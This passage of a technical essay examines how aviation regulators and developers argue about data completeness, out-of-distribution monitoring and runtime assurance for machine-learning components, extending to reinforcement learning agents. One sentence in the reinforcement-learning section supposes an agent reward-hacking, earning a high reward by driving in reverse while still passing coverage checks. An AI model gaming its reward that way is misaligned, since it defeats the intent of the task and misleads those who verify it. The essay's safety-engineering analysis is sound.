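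This works because, if conditions don't change, the next real flight is in almost the same position as the last flight in a shuffled list of the 10,000. That last flight has a 0.4% chance of being one of the 40 unique flights, whose kinds appear nowhere among the other 9,999.

The estimate can be imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For 10,000 flights, this gives a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate. The worst case requires a great many rare kinds, though. If the team saw 40 kinds once and 20 kinds twice, a common approximation would put q between about 0.2% and 0.6%.

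Safety depends more on the relative error, because the team has to know whether q is one in a thousand or one in a million. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can guarantee a small relative error, even with unlimited data, without some restriction on how the kinds are distributed. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) explains that the Good–Turing estimate achieves a small relative error if the frequencies of rare kinds roughly follow a power law, but not if they fall off geometrically. The estimate therefore works best when there is a long tail of rare kinds, which is also the most worrying situation for safety.

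With 10,000 flights, the smallest estimate above zero is one in 10,000, so the team can't use those flights to show that q is one in a million. If no kind occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, although rare kinds may still be missing from the records.

The Good–Turing method also requires the observations to be independent and come from one distribution, as *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) sets out. Flights on the same foggy morning are not independent, and an estimate from southern Spain doesn't apply to northern Norway.

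The estimate also depends on how the team decides what counts as a kind. If the team records only "fog", it will find few unique flights. If it records "fog over wet asphalt with a lorry beside the runway", nearly every flight will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. If the team classifies flights automatically by the six runway parameters, snow will never appear as a new kind, so the estimate will miss the same situations as the ODD. People who watch the recordings can do better, because they can notice something odd that they hadn't listed beforehand.

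The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The 40 unique events might all be as harmless as a distant hot-air balloon, or one of them might make the detector mistake a road for the runway. The team could check how the detector performed on those 40 flights, if they did not train it on them. If the detector succeeded on all 40, its failure rate on such events could still be as high as about 7%. Multiplying 7% by the 0.4% chance of a new kind gives about 0.03%. The 3/n rule gives the same rough limit for 10,000 flights without a failure, so counting the kinds has not reduced the number of flights the team needs.

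### What happens if the tail is heavy

More data should reduce q, but perhaps slowly. Suppose the number of different kinds in the records grows with the square root of the number of flights. Then q shrinks in inverse proportion to that square root. If q is 0.4% after 10,000 flights, the team needs a million flights to reach 0.04% and about 160 billion to reach one in a million.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives a simple example of this problem for self-driving cars. He imagines two fleets. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and each drives a billion miles of tests:

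| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| What the test drivers see | Every kind, about ten times each | About 1% of the kinds |
| Result of fixing everything they saw | With luck, no surprises remain | A surprise every 1.01 million miles |

Koopman calculates that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, driving that far improves the fleet by only 1%, even if every repair works. Closed test tracks, simulators and filling the cells of an ODD table do not solve the problem, because they cover only what developers have thought of.

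Koopman puts a question mark after his statement that the real world has a heavy tail, so it was then a hypothesis. A developer can test it with the Good–Turing estimate. Both fleets record about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, almost certainly none will have occurred only once. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the surprises will be the only one of their kind, so the developer should expect 99% of future surprises to be new. The developer can tell from the test log which situation applies, but can't get the missing data from it.

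*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that if rare situations form a heavy tail, repeatedly driving a car and fixing its failures may never make it acceptably safe. The car would also need to detect unexpected situations through monitoring during operation.

Runway approaches are much more uniform than city traffic, so their tail of rare situations may be lighter. A developer who relies on this assumption should support it with flight records, because neither the ODD nor the completeness score provides any evidence about it.

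### How the automotive standard treats the unknown

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, is a car industry standard that deals explicitly with unlisted situations. It covers hazards that arise although no part has broken. The cause may be a performance limit, such as a camera that works poorly in fog, or an insufficient specification. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of a car that can't handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. According to the draft, such an insufficiency can be known or unknown at any given time.

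The standard divides scenarios into four areas. The examples here are for the runway detector:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Clear approach with a high sun | Haze with the sun low ahead |
| Unknown | A balloon far from the runway | Snow that hides the markings |

Developers have to evaluate both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. They must show that the "residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence", according to the standard quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). None of EASA's data objectives requires an estimate of this residual risk.

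The requirement is sensible but hard to meet. Developers can look for unknown scenarios by varying the known parameters systematically or at random. This can reveal a dangerous combination of haze and worn markings, but it can't reveal snow if snow is not a parameter. Developers can also use records from vehicles in service, which contain unlisted factors, but only after someone has encountered them.

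*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* points out that nobody can anticipate all the rare cases in a complex and open operational design domain, yet ISO 21448 requires developers to determine how much those cases contribute to the risk. Some cases have no description in ordinary language because they consist of an unusual patch of pixels. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios may cost too much if their distribution has a heavy tail. A company could then lack the necessary confidence even though all its evidence suggests that the car is safe enough.

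*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) instead suggests separating unseen examples that resemble known ones closely enough to derive their labels automatically (known unknowns) from all other unseen examples (unknown unknowns). A mirrored image of a recorded runway would be a known unknown. If the developer can argue that nearly all safety-relevant cases are either known or known unknowns, errors on the remaining cases hardly matter. This amounts to claiming that q is very small, so the developer still needs evidence about q, and counting filled cells doesn't provide it.

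### Ordinary things in unfamiliar combinations

People often illustrate unlisted situations with bizarre objects. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, uses a disco ball as an example. If all unlisted situations were this strange, developers might reasonably hope they were too rare to matter.

Koopman describes a more ordinary failure in a recent essay. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The training data apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, where people often wear yellow (Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*). His 2018 slides show similar failures, in which systems missed a person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. Few people would think to list "next to a light pole" as a condition for a pedestrian detector.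 Koopman doesn't give failure rates, so these cases show that unlisted everyday factors can defeat a detector but not how often this happens.

How objects are combined can also change what they mean. A stop sign on a fixed pole requires a car to stop and then go when the road is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the same sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. An ODD with the parameters "stop sign", "pole" and "person" would put both scenes in the same cell, and a thousand images of pedestrians beside fixed signs would fill that cell even if no image showed a worker holding a sign.

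Developers can know about a situation and still struggle to train a car to handle it. Koopman cites a WIRED report of 29 March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo, the robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses. School buses are not an unlisted object, but the failure is relevant here because developers usually respond to a surprise by adding it to the list and collecting data. Koopman suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large model handles everything from the sensors to the driving, but says this is still uncertain.

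He also calls anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, however common it is on the road. This is a third definition, alongside the two from aviation. It makes an ordinary winter coat an edge case for a system trained only on data collected in summer.

### What can developers say in reply?

The simplest reply is that a coverage claim is conditional and applies only to the conditions in the stated ODD. Evidence for conventional software is conditional too, because compliance with DO-178C shows that the code meets its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong. A conditional claim is still useful because it supports a low p and shows an airline which conditions the evidence covers.

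This reply is correct, but a safety assessment needs the failure rate per flight hour in the real world, including the hours when the condition doesn't hold. A team that uses p as the overall rate implicitly sets q to zero. The reply works only if another part of the safety case deals with q.

Developers can at least make the doubt visible in the safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend writing "defeaters" into the argument. These are reasons a claim might not hold, such as untreated hazards or insufficient test coverage. The runway team could add the defeater "the ODD omits a factor that affects the detector" and then list its countermeasures, such as a review by pilots who fly in winter. A reviewer can then judge whether those measures are adequate. That judgement will usually be qualitative, since Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to calculate the remaining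 confidence is a research topic.

Narrowing the ODD is more effective. In the take-off example, there are too few data from below sea level, so Kaakai and colleagues restrict the model to altitudes of zero feet and above. That restriction addresses a known gap, but a developer can also exclude factors that nobody has named. If the team limits the detector to the ten airports where it recorded data, and to the months from April to October, it excludes most snow even if nobody on the team thought of snow. It also excludes unfamiliar terrain, foreign markings and many other things that come with a new place. However, the airline can then use the detector at only a few airports and for only part of the year. Some unlisted factors will still appear at familiar airports, such as new construction beside the runway.

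EASA's process doesn't end with the first list. Under DA-03, EASA tells applicants to pay attention to the "detection and management of novelties" while they refine the ODD, though it names no method for finding them. DM-08 then requires applicants to reassess the ODD near the end of development. Kaakai and colleagues also want developers to analyse outliers from service and update the ODD if necessary. These steps will probably catch common factors early, but a rare factor may first appear when passengers are on board. Learning from service is therefore easier to accept for functions whose failure the crew can handle.

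### Can the data define the ODD?

Developers could also derive the ODD from recordings of real operations instead of relying on what experts remember. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* proposes such a method because experts often produce incomplete ODDs for complex systems. They may know the range of each parameter but not how the parameters depend on one another. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility.

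Like kernel density estimation, the method places a smooth hill on each recorded condition x_i in the space of parameters:

α_i(x) = exp(−½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i))

The hill has a height of 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards zero with distance. The matrix Σ_i sets its width in each direction. The method then combines all the hills:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − α_i(x))

If three hills have heights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 at some condition, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76. The condition belongs to the ODD if the result reaches a threshold. Developers decide how often the method may wrongly exclude a valid condition, then use held-back data to set the threshold. If they also have examples they know are outside the ODD, the method narrows the hills around them until all of those examples fall below the threshold.

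The resulting ODD can have curved edges and holes, and the same data always produce the same ODD, whatever their order. These are advantages over a table of ranges, but someone still has to choose the parameters first. If the runway recordings contain only the original six parameters, an approach to a snow-covered runway becomes a point with an ordinary distance, visibility and sun position. The derived ODD will include those values but no information about the snow.

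Deriving an ODD from a dataset also risks circular reasoning. The ODD fits that dataset by construction, so a completeness score for the same data will tend to be high even if the team flew only in June. Mistakes in the data can also enlarge the ODD. If someone enters a distance in the wrong unit, the ODD will include the false value unless the team finds the error first.

The method is safer as a check on the experts than as a replacement for them. A team could write an ODD in the usual way, derive another from operational records, and examine every place where they differ. In the earlier example, where the ODD stopped at Mach 0.4, records from cargo flights would show take-offs at higher speeds. This comparison can correct ranges and dependencies, but to find a factor that nobody recorded, the team still has to look at the images, study the detector's errors, or ask people who fly in other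 places and seasons.

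## Can monitoring in operation make up for missing data?

A team that cannot find every missing factor before approval can try to detect the resulting problems in flight. A monitor on the aircraft checks for signs that the detector is operating outside its domain. If it finds any, the system ignores the detector's output and hands over to conventional equipment or the pilot. The team then doesn't have to collect images of snow, for example, as long as the monitor detects that something is wrong.

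Monitoring is also attractive because learned components make mistakes even in familiar conditions. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) note that models in the research literature rarely exceed 99% accuracy, or about one wrong answer in 100.

### What EASA asks for

EASA expects applicants to plan for monitoring from the start. These are the main objectives in Issue 02:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
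|---|---|
| DA-02 | Write requirements for monitoring the ODD and the performance, detecting OOD inputs and recording data |
| LM-13 | Test the trained model with OOD inputs, among other adverse cases |
| EXP-04, EXP-07 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in each output, and monitor that confidence |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether the inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution |
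| EXP-06 | Monitor whether the outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |

EASA considers monitoring relatively simple for a component with few inputs, such as altitude and speed, but much harder for images. For images, it suggests using a discriminator like the one it mentions for testing representativeness.

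EXP-05 covers distributions as well as ranges. An aircraft can compare a single visibility reading with the range in the ODD, but the team needs data from many flights to find out that haze is twice as common as they assumed. Part of the monitoring therefore has to happen on the ground, with recorded data.

EASA accepts that monitoring can make up for some weaknesses in the data. If an applicant only partly meets the learning-assurance objectives, which include data objectives, an extra layer of protection can reduce the remaining risk. But this layer can't compensate for gaps in the safety assessment, and the applicant must evaluate the layer as part of that assessment.

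### How a simple monitor can overrule a network

The usual design is called runtime assurance. ASTM International, an American standards body, describes it in F3269-21, a standard practice for functions that are too complex to prove safe before they enter service. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, summarise the design, which has four parts:

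- a complex function, such as a neural network
- a safety monitor, which compares the function's outputs with limits that the developer set in advance
- a recovery function, which is simpler and already trusted
- a switch, which gives control to the recovery function when the monitor finds a violation

Safety then depends mainly on the last three parts, which engineers can develop with conventional methods.

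Cofer and colleagues demonstrated TaxiNet, a system in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline and a monitor uses position sensors, inertial sensors and computer vision to detect large deviations. If snow causes the network to make errors and the aircraft drifts, the monitor can react without any information about snow. Kaakai and colleagues also suggest monitoring outputs to deal with unlisted factors, because the effects of these factors may be detectable even if the factors themselves are not.

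This kind of monitor needs a second source of information about the right answer. That source can be much coarser than the camera, and if it were as good, there would be little need for the network. For example, satellite navigation accurate to ten metres may be too imprecise to guide a landing. It can still expose a runway detector that is wrong by 200 metres, but not one that is wrong by five.

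Torens and colleagues note that the ASTM standard gives only generic guidance on where to set the limits and does not require any particular way of switching. A badly designed switch could jump back and forth between the two functions. They also see a major gap in how the standard relates to aviation's assurance levels, so a developer may not know how rigorously to develop the monitor.

If there is no second source, the monitor has to check the inputs. The two approaches can be combined. Bloomfield and colleagues' safety-monitor template has an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. For the runway detector, these could check the weather, the camera and the detector's output.

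### Three ways to recognise an unusual input

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built an input monitor for an air taxi. A network checks images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing site, and the taxi must not land if anyone is there.

The simplest method is to check that measurable parameters are within their allowed ranges. The ODD allows heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10° of the vertical, and positions inside a set of virtual fences. To find the height above ground, the monitor takes the altitude from satellite navigation and subtracts the height of the terrain on a map. This method is easy to verify, but it can only check parameters that somebody listed.

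The monitor also looks for unusual images by measuring each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (as a substitute for contrast) and share of pixels that lie on edges. The team calculates the same four values for all training images, fits a curve to each, and chooses a cut-off beyond which there are too few examples to trust the network.

Checking the numbers one at a time can miss unusual combinations, so the team also uses the Mahalanobis distance:

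d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x contains the numbers for the new image, μ contains their averages in the training data, and S describes how much those numbers vary and how they vary together. Suppose brightness and edges usually rise together in the runway images, with a correlation of 0.9, because sunlight produces sharp shadows. An image that is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. An image of a snow-covered airfield might be two standard deviations above average in brightness but two below in edges. Neither value is extreme, but the distance is about 8.9, so a monitor with a cut-off of 4 would reject the image even if nobody had anticipated snow.

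A monitor can also use values that the network itself calculates. An image classifier scores each possible answer and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The monitor rejects the image if the highest share is too low. In a related method, the monitor measures how far the network's internal values for an image are from those for the training images. These methods might react to differences that the four image measures miss.

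The more a monitor relies on learning, the less it resembles the simple, verified monitor in the runtime-assurance design. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves out neural out-of-distribution detectors for this reason. A learned detector would need its own training and assurance, and even its own operational design domain, so the developer would have to argue about missing data again, this time for the detector's training data.

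### What happened in a flight test

Torens and colleagues tested their monitor on a drone in October 2022, with mannequins instead of people. They recorded 6,993 images on twelve flights and labelled a random sample of 587:

| Measure | All test images | Only images within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins that the network found | 51% | 87% |

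Removing the images from outside the ODD clearly helped, but the size of the improvement depends on how the team planned the flights. The team deliberately broke at least one limit on six of the twelve flights, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°. An operator who rarely left the ODD would see a much smaller improvement.

The network also missed 13% of the mannequins within the ODD, and a range check can't help with those. The drone can hover and take several images, but this helps only if the network doesn't miss the same person in every image.

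To test the image measures, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens on the last flight. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so a monitor using only those measures would probably have missed the fault. The edge measure never exceeded 0.01 on the blurred images and never fell below 0.1 on the others, so any limit between these values would have given no misses and no false alarms. But all the blurred images came from one flight with one kind of blur, and the team could see the gap before choosing a limit.

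Torens and colleagues do not report a miss rate or false-alarm rate for the complete monitor. They also had not yet connected it to the autopilot, so they could not test whether the whole sequence of detecting, switching and recovering is safe.

Even a small false alarm rate can produce many false alarms in operation. Researchers who compare OOD detectors often set the limit so that 95% of ordinary images pass. A runway detector that processes 300 images per approach would then raise an average of 15 false alarms per approach. The system could respond only after five alarms in a row, which takes just over a second at four images a second. This would remove most isolated false alarms, but not those caused by something that persists, such as ordinary haze.

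### How much does a monitor reduce the risk?

In the previous section, the overall failure rate was limited to (1 − q)p + q, where q is the share of approaches in unsampled conditions and p is the limit on the failure rate in sampled ones. If a monitor misses a share m of the unsampled cases, and the fallback is always safe, the limit becomes

(1 − q)p + q·m

With q at one in a thousand and m at 5%, the second term is 5 in 100,000 approaches. This is a twentieth of the rate without a monitor, but still 50 times a p of one in a million. It also exceeds the limit for a function whose failure would be "major", which was 2 in 100,000 approaches in the earlier example. To meet that limit, the monitor could miss at most 2% of the unsampled cases. To show this by the 3/n rule, the team would need to test the monitor on about 150 independent cases, and it would have to catch every one.

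The detector may still work in some of the cases the monitor misses, which would make the true risk lower. But the team can't assume the two fail independently. If both use the same image, a thin layer of snow that looks like pale concrete could cause both to fail. EASA asks applicants who rely on redundancy to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated.

The fallback also carries some risk, and every false alarm triggers it. Suppose that one handover in 10,000 ends in a failure. The table compares three settings of the same monitor, with p at one in a million and q at one in a thousand:

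| Setting | Missed unsampled cases | False alarms, as a share of ordinary approaches | Failures per million approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 0.1% | 201 |
| Medium | 5% | 5% | 56 |
| Strict | 0.1% | 50% | 52 |

The strict setting almost eliminates failures after missed cases, but nearly all of the 52 remaining failures occur during handovers, most of which are unnecessary. It also makes the detector unavailable on half of all approaches and is barely safer than the medium setting.

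### Can anyone measure the miss rate?

A team can measure the monitor's false alarms on ordinary flights, but to measure misses it needs unusual images, which somebody has to choose. If the monitor rejects every test image that is blurred, shows a motorway or was taken at night, the team knows the miss rate for those kinds of image but not for snow. The value of m therefore has the same weakness as the ODD, because it depends on what people thought of.

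The team can reduce this problem by treating known conditions as unknown. It removes all haze from the training data, rebuilds the detector and the monitor, and checks whether the monitor rejects haze. It then repeats this for worn markings, a low sun and so on. If the monitor rejects all of 20 conditions, its miss rate for new conditions could still be as high as about 14%, and the team would need about 60 conditions to get below 5%. The estimate is valid only if future surprises resemble the tested conditions, and conditions that nobody has thought of may be harder to detect.

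Fang and colleagues also proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn to detect OOD inputs in general. One reason is that ordinary and OOD inputs can overlap. The best boundary between them then depends on what the OOD inputs are like, and the training data contain none.

This rules out a universal guarantee, but a monitor can still be useful. Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which OOD detection is learnable. Restricting a detector to one camera and ten airports makes its task easier than recognising any unusual input in any setting, but the developer would still have to argue that the restricted task meets such conditions.

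*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more practical criticism. It argues that common detectors measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. Confidence-based methods measure how strongly the network favours one of its possible answers over the others. Feature-based methods measure distances between the network's internal representations of inputs, which it learned for a different task. For instance, a runway detector might confidently mark a wide, straight road as a runway because it has learned to detect long grey strips with white lines. It might also give a low confidence score to a hazy runway, even if the training data contained thousands of them.

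One reply is that a safety monitor only has to recognise images on which the detector is likely to be wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. Rejecting a hazy runway because the network's confidence is low may then be the right decision. This supports using confidence measures as one of several checks, but they don't help with the road, where the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. To catch that error, the aircraft needs other information, such as its position on a map.

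### When is there a safe fallback?

Whether monitoring can make up for missing data in the runway detector depends on the airport and the time left before touchdown. Two miles out, the crew can switch to radio guidance or abandon the approach and climb away. At an airport without radio guidance, the pilot may have to find the runway in the same haze that impaired the detector. A few seconds before touchdown, even a correct alarm may come too late. An earlier warning would help. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a way to train monitors to predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD, but these monitors also depend on their training data.

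The air taxi can hover and look again, fly to another landing site, or ask a remote pilot for help. Each of these options uses energy, and Torens and colleagues note that a false detection can become dangerous once the alternatives run out. An attacker could cause many false detections in several places at once.

Other functions have no easy fallback. A collision-avoidance system can't hand over to a pilot who has only seconds to work out which way to turn. If a network replaced lookup tables because they were too large for the aircraft's computer, the tables can't serve as one either.

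Handing over to a person is not automatically safe. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal situations. A pilot who has watched the detector succeed on a thousand approaches may be slow to take over if it fails on the next one. The most automated systems, which Proposed Issue 03 covers, may have no one on board to take over.

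The network also becomes less valuable as the fallback improves, and it adds little if a conventional function can do the whole job in all conditions. The case for monitoring is therefore strongest when the network improves comfort, cost or efficiency and the fallback is less convenient but safe. It is weakest when the network makes possible an operation that could not otherwise take place.

### Can developers learn from service?

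Monitoring can also supply the missing data. Under SA-02 and SA-03, EASA wants applicants to decide before entry into service which data to record, what limits to set and how often to evaluate the results. One purpose is to check whether the assumptions about the ODD still hold. The recordings should be detailed enough to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during a deviation and, if possible, before it. An aircraft also needs memory that can survive a crash, for accident investigations.

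If the monitor rejects 30 approaches in January, someone can look at the images, notice the snow and add it to the ODD. The team must then collect more winter images and train and verify a new version before the fleet can use it, because EASA does not accept models that learn in flight.

The team should check the images that the monitor accepted as well as those it rejected, since the worst failures are the ones it missed. After each landing, the team behind a runway detector can use the recorded flight path and the known position of the runway to calculate what the detector should have reported. This reveals confident errors too, if the aircraft keeps data from every approach or a random sample of them.

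How quickly the team learns about a condition depends on how rare it is. A fleet that makes 400 approaches a day will, on average, meet a condition that occurs in one approach in a thousand every two or three days, and one that occurs in one in a million about every seven years. If there are thousands of conditions as rare as the second, as in Koopman's example with many kinds of surprise, the fleet will keep meeting new ones throughout its life.

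Learning from failures in operation is acceptable if the first failure is a nuisance or the crew can easily handle it. If the first failure is catastrophic, each lesson comes from an accident. A monitor helps by raising an alarm in many cases that would otherwise be first failures. With a miss rate of 5%, it would miss about two of 40 new kinds of event the first time they occur. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the detector does in those two cases, which nobody knows in advance.

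Developers can gain some experience without this risk by installing the detector on aircraft that don't use its output. The crew lands as usual, and the developers compare the output with the actual flight path. This is probably the best way to find common gaps, but it can't establish very low failure rates.

EASA says it will revisit its initial exclusion of levels A and B once it has more experience with machine learning. Experience with less critical functions can show whether monitors, recordings and handovers work as planned, but not how a new camera-based function will behave the first time it operates in a condition missing from its data. At level A, a failure on that first occasion could be fatal.

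## Do the requirements work for reinforcement learning and general-purpose models?

The data requirements suit a runway detector fairly well. Its developers collect the images themselves and can describe many of the conditions with a few parameters. The weather doesn't depend on what the detector reports, and the detector doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it. Each of these assumptions weakens as systems become more general.

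### Data that depend on the system's own actions

In supervised learning, developers collect examples and then train a model on them. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the current situation (the state), takes an action and receives a score (the reward). The next state depends partly on that action. Training adjusts the agent's rule for choosing actions, called a policy, to increase the total reward.

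This process has no fixed dataset, because every change to the policy changes the situations the agent meets. For a task with T steps, the share of time that a policy π spends in state s is

d_π(s) = (1/T) Σ P(s_t = s | π)

where the sum runs over all steps t. The proportions that representative data should match therefore depend on π, and nobody knows the final π until training is over.

Suppose a developer trains an agent to avoid other aircraft in a million simulated encounters. In the first 100,000, the agent turns left and right equally often. It then learns that left usually works better, and turns right in only 1% of the remaining 900,000. Right turns make up 5.9% of the turns in training but only 1% of the finished agent's turns. The developer could train again with different proportions of left and right turns, but this might produce a different policy, which would need different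 proportions again.

Matching the proportions might not even be desirable. If high ground ever rules out a left turn, the agent has to rely on its experience of right turns, about 85% of which dates from when it was still flying badly.

An agent's mistake can also lead to a situation in which it makes more mistakes, whereas an image classifier that makes a mistake usually gets an ordinary image next. Even a small chance of error adds up over many steps. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of leaving familiar states at each step, it has a 39% chance of doing so at some point in 500 steps.

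The developer can still use part of the usual approach, setting ranges and target distributions for the weather and the starting positions of the aircraft, because these don't depend on the agent. The behaviour of other pilots is harder to describe this way because they react to what the agent does.

### Scenarios in place of datasets

Proposed Issue 03 extends the data requirements to training scenarios, which applicants would manage on the first V of the W-shaped process, according to mefby.

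This is a sensible change because an applicant can choose the scenarios but not the states that follow. However, a complete set of scenarios doesn't guarantee that the agent has experienced all the important states. Even if the developer of the collision-avoidance agent included every combination of speed, altitude and heading for the other aircraft, the trained agent might have little practice at recovering from a bad right turn, because it rarely makes one. The developer would have to anticipate this and start some scenarios in the middle of a bad turn.

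Binding rules for reinforcement learning agents are further away. EASA's proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to extend them to reinforcement learning and generative AI later, according to Unmanned Airspace. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that, as of September 2026, EASA still had to respond to public comments even on the existing proposal.

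### How AMLAS changes

The University of York's adaptation of AMLAS, described in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, gives more detail. It keeps the six stages, but Stage 3 produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of three datasets. The four data properties now apply mainly to the simulator and the way the agent explores it:

| Property | What it means for a dataset | What it means for reinforcement learning |
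|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The labels are correct | The simulator reproduces real dynamics |
| Completeness | The data cover the operating domain | The simulator covers the operating environment |
| Relevance | The data resemble those the system will receive | The simulated inputs resemble those of the deployed system |
| Balance | There are enough samples of each class or condition | The training plan encourages the agent to explore, and to revisit states where appropriate |

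The worked example is a small simulated vehicle that delivers goods. It takes 48 range readings as input and controls the speed of its two wheels. It should reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

The training plan places all objects at random. After the vehicle passed the developers' own tests, a separate verification team ran 500 more random trials and 250 trials in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The developers had no access to the verification plan.

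| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | at most 20 steps | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The York researchers conclude that the vehicle fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they recommend going back to Stage 3. A plan can cover every position in principle and still give an agent little practice in a difficult one. Random placement allows starts near the obstacle, but in a four-by-four-metre arena only about 1% of random starts would be that close, so 500 trials would include about five.

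The evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. With 500 trials, the margin of error on 60.8% is about four percentage points, so the true success rate could be below 60% even for random starts. The difference between 60.8% and 57.6% could also easily be due to chance. The requirement for unsafe zones limits the time spent in them during each mission, but the table gives only an average. Many missions could spend more than 20 steps in the zones and the average could still be 15.51.

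The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 trials and checked whether it met the requirements. As printed, the formulas for these requirements mix up reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they would require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results are plausible (60.4% reach the goal and 5.8% collide), so this is probably a misprint. But a computer can check a wrong formula without revealing the error, so someone independent should read the formulas.

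A bigger problem is that developers design the reward in Stage 4, but the reward influences which states the agent explores, and therefore the completeness and balance that they argued for in Stage 3. In the example, the vehicle loses 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. If the developers raised the first penalty to 5, the vehicle would probably learn to stay further away from the zones, and would get less practice at leaving them. The York researchers plan to study this overlap between the stages. Until they do, developers should treat the data argument as provisional and check it again whenever they change the reward.

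Coverage also doesn't protect against reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward by doing something undesirable. For example, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage the goods. It would still pass the coverage check because it would visit the same places.

### The simulator as evidence

The York researchers assume that their simulator models the vehicle perfectly. Nobody can assume this of a simulator that models aircraft and pilots, so its accuracy needs its own assurance. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, propose a way to do this for a simulation of UK airspace used to train and test agents for air traffic control.

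*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a simulation that draws on more than 20 million flights recorded by NATS, the British air traffic control company. One agent trained in the simulation has learned to recommend turns and altitude changes that keep aircraft apart and close to their planned routes.

The data cover twenty million flights, but human controllers gave the instructions on those flights. The records can show what traffic enters a sector and how aircraft respond to the usual instructions. If the agent prefers many small turns where a human controller would give one large turn, there may be few records of how crews respond. The simulator would then have to extrapolate in the very situations where the agent acts differently from human controllers.

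Training can worsen the effects of a simulator's errors, because the agent looks for whatever earns a high reward. If the simulated aircraft climb slightly too fast, an agent may learn to separate them by margins that real aircraft can't achieve. A simulator can therefore be accurate on average for human instructions but too optimistic for a particular agent's. Developers would need to compare the simulator with real flights under the kinds of instructions the agent gives, and repeat the comparison if retraining changes those instructions.

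### Models that somebody else trained

Many companies will buy a model instead of training one. Issue 02 has three objectives for reusing models. Under RU-01, the applicant assesses the impact of the reuse, including whether the model's original ODD fits the new one and whether the supplier's documentation is adequate. Under RU-02, the applicant analyses whether the functions of a purchased model meet its requirements. Under RU-03, the applicant identifies functions it won't use and prepares to deactivate them.

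The applicant can't repeat the supplier's data collection, so it applies the data-management objectives to its own test dataset and relies on the supplier's documentation as evidence for much of the rest. This is reasonable for a purchased runway detector if the supplier can say which airports, cameras and seasons its images came from.

A large language model, a network trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text, fits this route less well. EASA limited Issue 02 to machine learning, including deep learning, and left generative AI based on these models to later issues.

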